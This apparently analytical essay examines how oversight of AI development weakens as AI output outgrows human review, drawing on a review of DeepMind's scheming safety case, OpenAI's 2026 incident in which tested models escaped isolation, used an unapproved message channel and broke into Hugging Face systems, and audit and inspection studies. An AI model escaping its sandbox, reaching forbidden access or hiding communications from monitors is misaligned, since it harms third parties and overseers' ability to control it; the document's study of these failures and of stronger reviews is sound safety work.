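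Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024. At 200 lines an hour, the upper limit for the more successful reviewers in Kemerer and Paulk's study, a colleague needed half an hour to read them, or 18 seconds a line. The same engineer now contributes 45 times as much, or 4,500 lines a day. A colleague who still read every line in half an hour would have 0.4 seconds for each. The table shows what a colleague could do with different amounts of reading time.

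| Reading time per day | Time per line, if the colleague reads everything | Share of the code the colleague could read at 200 lines an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 2% |
| 4 hours | 3.2 seconds | 18% |
| 8 hours | 6.4 seconds | 36% |

The 100-line starting figure is invented, but the 45-fold reduction in time per line does not depend on it. Anthropic's engineers now increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line, which leaves them more time to read. But even an engineer who spent all day reading could carefully read only about a third of one colleague's output in this example.

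People must therefore be skimming, choosing what to read, or leaving much of the reading to software. Any of these could be reasonable. Code for an experiment that will run once needs less attention than code that controls access to model weights, and some of the increase may be tests or automatically generated files. An AI reviewer can also keep up with 45 times as much code, which no human team could do without adding people.

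The filing's figures do not measure the quality of review, but they show that a 2024 rule requiring a second engineer to approve every change would now cover far more changes, even if its wording had not changed. At the business software company that He and colleagues studied, the volume of changes only tripled, but the share reviewed by a person still fell.

### How oversight could fade without ill intent

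An outside review of Google DeepMind's work describes what this kind of reliance could lead to. In 2025 DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

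Six people reviewed the argument, each for about one day a week over three months. They published their findings in April 2026 as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. One path to harm that they identified requires no scheming at all:

1. Teams start using AI for low-risk work, such as documentation, simple tests and code review.
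2. The work is good, so managers give the AI more freedom and check it less.
3. Senior engineers hand over their own tasks, at first under close supervision and later under less.
4. AI writes most of the new software or runs much of the research, and people no longer understand the work well enough to notice a serious fault or to step in.

The reviewers call the result a functional loss of control. The AI may still be trying to do what its developers want, but they can no longer tell whether it is succeeding, and safety measures designed for the old software may not suit the new.

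The reviewers arrived at this path through analysis. They had little contact with DeepMind and did not report that its staff had reached any of these stages. They considered the path "highly plausible" where oversight is not robust. They gave a lower rating, low to moderate but rising, to paths in which a misaligned model deliberately weakens safety systems through its routine work. Both ratings are judgements, and the first also relies on the history of organisational drift in other industries, so the hindsight objection applies to it.

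The second step deserves the most suspicion. A manager who has seen an AI complete a thousand ordinary tasks well has good evidence that it can do ordinary tasks, but much less evidence about rare, severe faults. A run of clean releases has the same limitation. The step still feels justified each time, and taking it makes the next step easier to defend.

When an AI redesigns an evaluation, it makes choices about what to measure, and someone has to understand those choices to know what a passing score means. Control does not require understanding every detail. Programmers have long relied on compilers, which translate their code into instructions for a computer, without reading the output. But a compiler does one well-defined job, and engineers have tested the common ones for decades.

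Over-reliance could also undermine DeepMind's argument even if the model stayed the same. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to succeed. If staff check less of the AI's work, the AI needs less stealth. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not specified what this oversight consisted of. They added that AI may produce more work than people can review, and that the people checking it are subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure.

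DeepMind had already identified some of the related weaknesses, and the reviewers praised it for publishing the argument. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had meant it only as research. The safety case was supposed to remain valid for the model's immediate successors for four months. The review took three months, so even if it had started on the day of publication, only one month would have been left when it ended.

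### OpenAI's unmonitored tests

In July 2026 OpenAI had useful automated reviewers but was not using them on some of its riskiest work. While the company was testing how well several models could hack, some of them got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not extended the protections on its public products to all of its internal evaluations.

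| Protection | Where OpenAI already used it | What OpenAI found afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software | Public products | In a later test, they could make attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times rarer |
| A model that reviews an agent's actions | Public products | It would have flagged many of the dangerous actions |
| Monitors that read a model's written reasoning | Many major training runs and most internal use of coding agents | They would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face |

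None of these protections covered these evaluations. The breach of Hugging Face began on about 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July. If the monitors had covered the evaluations, they might have alerted OpenAI at least a week earlier.

That estimate may be somewhat generous because it refers to the monitoring system OpenAI was using in August, after the company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. The monitors it had in early July might have missed more.

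OpenAI used weaker safeguards in these evaluations because it wanted to find out what the models could do, and a safeguard that blocks hacking would defeat a test of hacking. This reason is less convincing for a monitor that only reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff, since such a monitor need not affect the score. OpenAI has since made this kind of monitoring mandatory in evaluations where its more capable models use tools, so it evidently thinks that monitoring is compatible with measuring what a model can do.

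OpenAI's account describes a gap in monitoring coverage. Nothing in it suggests that the monitors had once run on these evaluations and were later switched off. The gap resembles the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, where classifiers that protected the public did not cover another group of users. In both cases, the company had built a safeguard for its products but had not applied it to work that never reached a customer.

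A second failure began with a warning in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 5 July, after a related outage, the company opened a security incident. Its security team closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the affected service, and the evaluations resumed. But the leaders handling the response did not know that the agents had been using the message channel, or how significant that was. They treated this as a security problem and did not see that the models had repeatedly worked around their restrictions. By 8 July, agents had found another way to reach the internet.

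This fits what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The observation from May could have been missing when the company decided to resume even if nobody hid it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on, so better communication between two teams might not have been enough. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run.

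These organisational findings come mainly from OpenAI. CrowdStrike and other outside advisers helped validate its understanding of the incident. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated independently, but they studied the models' behaviour. An inquiry with the powers of the House committee that investigated Boeing might have learned more about why the gap existed.

### Whether competition caused the gap

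OpenAI's account does not attribute the missing safeguards to competition, but journalists have found evidence of schedule pressure. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

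If that is right, "gap" is an incomplete description, because at least some executives knew about a weakness in monitoring and chose to carry on. That is closer to an open decision, although only people inside the company knew about it. The emails may not have been about the hacking tests specifically. The model mainly responsible for the breach was also a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a launch date cannot directly explain why it went unmonitored. A launch date could explain why OpenAI had become used to running evaluations that way.

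A release deadline does not by itself show pressure from competitors. The more direct claims about competition concern OpenAI's security in general. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites five people familiar with the matter. It says that employees took security concerns to senior leaders and the board, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Some of these concerns predate ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so those are weak evidence about a decision in 2026. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense.

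OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security. A spokesperson told the Times that the company takes every safety concern seriously but recognised that it needed to improve faster, according to Yang (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report. The summary also quotes an outside commentator, Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, who thought OpenAI had been more intent on beating its competitors than on strengthening its infrastructure.

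After the incident, however, the company paused a form of training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. AsiaOne reports that a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work that month. These decisions were commercially costly, but they came after a public breach, and the employees who had asked for better monitoring beforehand seem not to have got it.

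Yang reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which their most capable systems left test environments and attacked outside computers without the company knowing, though OpenAI had the most incidents. Competition could explain why several rivals protected similar work poorly. Another possible explanation is that models became able to break out so quickly that even a developer with no rivals might have been surprised.

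## Evidence on measures that keep reviews effective

Researchers have studied how checks weaken far more often than they have tested ways to keep them working. The best studies are of pollution audits and workplace inspections, where sites were chosen at random for stricter treatment. None of these studies took place at an AI company, so they are better evidence about incentives than about any particular test of an AI model.

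### Auditors whom the factory cannot choose

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory used to hire and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half of them to a system with four changes:

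- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of repeat readings exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting auditors who were more honest.

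Plants under the new system also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had good reason to fear an honest audit because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. Accurate audits might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

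Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, although something else could have changed that year. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average fall in emissions. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither the auditor nor the regulator any choice in the assignment.

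Frontier AI developers choose their external testers, much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors, and also control the testers' access. An outside body could instead assign testers at random, pay them, and have a second team repeat some of their work. But few groups can test a frontier model, so the outside body would have few to draw from.

### Inspections assigned by lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. The inspected firms then had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs than the comparison group. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or a firm's chance of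 survival.

The injury counts in the workplace inspection study came from insurance claims rather than firms' own logs. Inspectors often make a firm keep better records, so its logged injuries can rise even while the workplace gets safer. An AI company that strengthens its safety reviews should likewise expect its recorded faults to rise, even if its systems are getting safer, because better reviewers will miss fewer of them.

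In testimony to Congress (2012), Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but the US Department of Labor's review rated its evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not know which other firms had been in the lottery, so they had to pick comparison firms by matching on industry, region and size.

A larger study of a federal programme avoided that problem because the researchers had the full list of 13,251 workplaces in the lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being selected reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, or 4% for the workplaces that inspectors visited. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later estimated the reduction at 9% over five years. The 4% figure does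 not adjust for the 24% of comparison workplaces that inspectors visited in later years, which probably explains some of the difference.

These effects are not large, but a single inspection seems to have some benefit for years. Johnson and colleagues also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Some random selection is still worth keeping, because it lets an organisation find out whether its inspections work.

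### False threats in real luggage

Airports routinely test screeners with planted threats. X-ray machines add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the machine added it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this exposes screeners to threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance.

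The share of planted threats that screeners find is a fairly good measure of their performance. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of them were also more likely to catch testers who tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the planted ones, so a score of 90% on planted threats does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real ones.

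About 100 planted threats per screener gave scores reliable enough to compare groups, provided the images were sufficiently difficult. Judging an individual screener took more than 200 on average. Scores rose over the four years until most screeners did well, which made it harder to distinguish good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. A software company that kept reusing the same planted bugs would face the same uncertainty.

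There is less evidence that planted threats make screeners more attentive. Buser and colleagues had no comparison airport without planted threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports laboratory experiments in which students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, adding trials with planted targets raised the share of rare targets they found from 68% to 76%, without a significant increase in false alarms. Students got no better at finding targets that were never planted, such as an O when every planted target was a T. Planted bugs may likewise teach reviewers to look for the kinds of bug that the company plants.

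### Twenty planted faults at a review gate

Suppose a company secretly adds 20 known faults to the work awaiting review, and the review passes the test if reviewers catch at least 14. Someone keeps a list of the added faults and removes any that reviewers miss. The table gives the chance of passing at different catch rates, both for this test and for a larger one with the same 70% pass mark.

| True catch rate | Chance of catching at least 14 of 20 | Chance of catching at least 70 of 100 |
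| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 91% | 99% |
| 75% | 79% | 90% |
| 60% | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 6% | Less than 0.1% |

Twenty planted faults are enough to detect a collapse in a gate's catch rate, but not a gradual decline. A gate whose catch rate has slipped from 80% to 75% will usually pass either test. To have an 80% chance of detecting that slip, the company would need to plant about 1,100 faults before it and another 1,100 after. That may be feasible for code review at a large developer, which handles a huge number of changes, but not for a release decision made six times a year.

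Developers can test their release reviewers by planting a fault in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Four teams are too few to estimate how often reviewers would catch such faults, but the result suggests that access can matter as much as time for external testers.

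### Who has the power to stop

A reviewer who finds a fault needs somebody to act on it. Before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme could waive its own technical requirements. The accident investigation board recommended giving that power to a separate technical authority, funded by headquarters and not responsible for cost or schedule. NASA first set one up under its chief engineer, then in 2006 moved much of the work to its field centres. It now has separate authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. Their staff can take a disagreement with a project manager up their own chain of command, as far as NASA's administrator.

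An early test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery returned safely. The safe return is little evidence of whether Griffin was right. But unlike the Thiokol engineers' objections before Challenger, these objections reached the top of the agency, and a named person took responsibility for rejecting them.

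NASA did not maintain this separation everywhere. *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme building NASA's new rocket and crew capsule. It found that some officials held technical authority while also sharing responsibility for the programme's cost and schedule. The Columbia board had wanted to remove this conflict, and the auditors recommended that NASA end it.

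OpenAI adopted a different kind of rule in August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. OpenAI says it expects this pause for the most severe alerts.

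OpenAI's responders can pause a run merely because they are unsure, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had to prove that a launch was unsafe. OpenAI's rule also works if everyone is too busy to investigate, which is when a review is most likely to fail.

OpenAI's monitoring system has several weak points. Up to an hour can pass between detection and a pause, and agents can do a lot in that time. The monitors rely heavily on a model's written reasoning, which Fortune notes is not always an accurate guide to its goals. OpenAI has also not published who can stop a run or approve restarting it, and the pause may be short if a manager with a deadline can approve the restart.

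False alarms could also weaken the rule by teaching staff to dismiss alerts. In a hypothetical year with 100 severe alerts, only one of them real, someone who dismissed every alert would be right 99% of the time. OpenAI could guard against this by staging a few alerts and checking whether staff pause the run, as airports test screeners with fake weapons.

### What outside reviewers can see

In November 2026, an outside review by METR corrected Anthropic's August risk report, concluding that it had understated how much the company's AI research was speeding up. In a separate assessment that month, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

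The speed matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, so METR's work may not have prompted the decision.

METR could make its estimate only because Anthropic let it see internal data. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying its publication could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

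Reviewers with less access can still find flaws in an argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which is based mainly on published documents, challenges DeepMind's claim that only a model as stealthy as the best humans could cause severe harm. It cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 2012 even though nobody had hidden anything. Faulty software the firm had installed sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

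However, DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm" or describe in detail which teams would use the model. The reviewers had to supply their own definition, and they could not compare the argument with what DeepMind's staff did each day. Outsiders who see only a company's paper could fail to notice that the company does not carry out the review it describes.

### Three state laws

American states have begun to require some outside scrutiny. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

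| Law | Main requirements | How a gate that exists only on paper might come to light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | An employee reports it, or it lets through a fault that causes an incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | It lets through a fault that causes an incident |
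| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 | An auditor examines how the gate works in practice |

Publishing a framework makes open decisions easier to see, but it reveals little about how carefully anyone follows it. SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false statements about complying with their own frameworks. This ban could catch a company that skips a promised review. It would be harder to use against a company whose staff complete every review in a minute, because the company could truthfully say the reviews were done.

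Incident reports come after the damage, and a weak review process can go years without a severe incident. New York's shorter reporting deadline speeds up the response but doesn't make hidden weaknesses easier to find. The state's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

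Illinois's audits are the most promising of these measures, provided that auditors look beyond documents. An older safety rule in California requires employers to have a written programme for preventing injuries. A study by the research organisation RAND found that injuries fell by 20% at workplaces that inspectors cited for breaking the rule's specific requirements, but found no evidence that the statewide rate of workplace deaths had fallen after the rule came in (reported in Medical Xpress, 2012). John Mendeloff, who led the study, thought the rule had limited effect mainly because inspectors often checked only the written programme.

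An auditor in Illinois could avoid that mistake by sampling past reviews at random, asking the reviewers what they examined, and checking whether they had time to do it. If the developer allowed it, planting faults to see whether reviewers catch them would be even better.

### When the safeguard turns into paperwork

Critics of new requirements can reasonably argue that audits and tests may also become mere procedure. Ontario's hospitals reported near-universal use of the surgical checklist, but it had little measurable benefit. Gujarat's old audit system is an even better example because it was strict on paper. Auditors had to be qualified and renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports, and a plant that filed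 no report risked closure.

A factory could buy an audit for less than the cost of taking the measurements. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and hardly used them. Annual audits of AI developers could also become unreliable and go mostly unused if each developer chose its own auditor and nobody repeated the auditor's work.

Barkett and colleagues argue that adding rules is unlikely to be enough, since deviance can become normal even among people who follow the rules. They recommend safety teams that do not report to managers under pressure to ship, evaluators funded by someone other than the developer, and written replies to every safety objection. These proposals fit the Gujarat results, but nobody has tested them at an AI company. Written replies look the easiest to turn into a formality, because a manager can send the same reply to every objection.

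Unannounced repeats and planted faults make reviews harder to fake because they check a reviewer's answer against something the reviewer does not control. A team can complete a checklist without looking at the work, but it has to look to find a planted bug. Planted faults need replacing once reviewers learn to recognise them, and people with no stake in the result should choose the new ones.

These measures also cost money. Auditors in the Gujarat trial received about 45,000 rupees per plant, compared with the 24,000 that factories typically reported paying under the old system. A company could recover some of the cost by testing its reviews with planted faults and dropping any review that catches nothing the other checks would miss.
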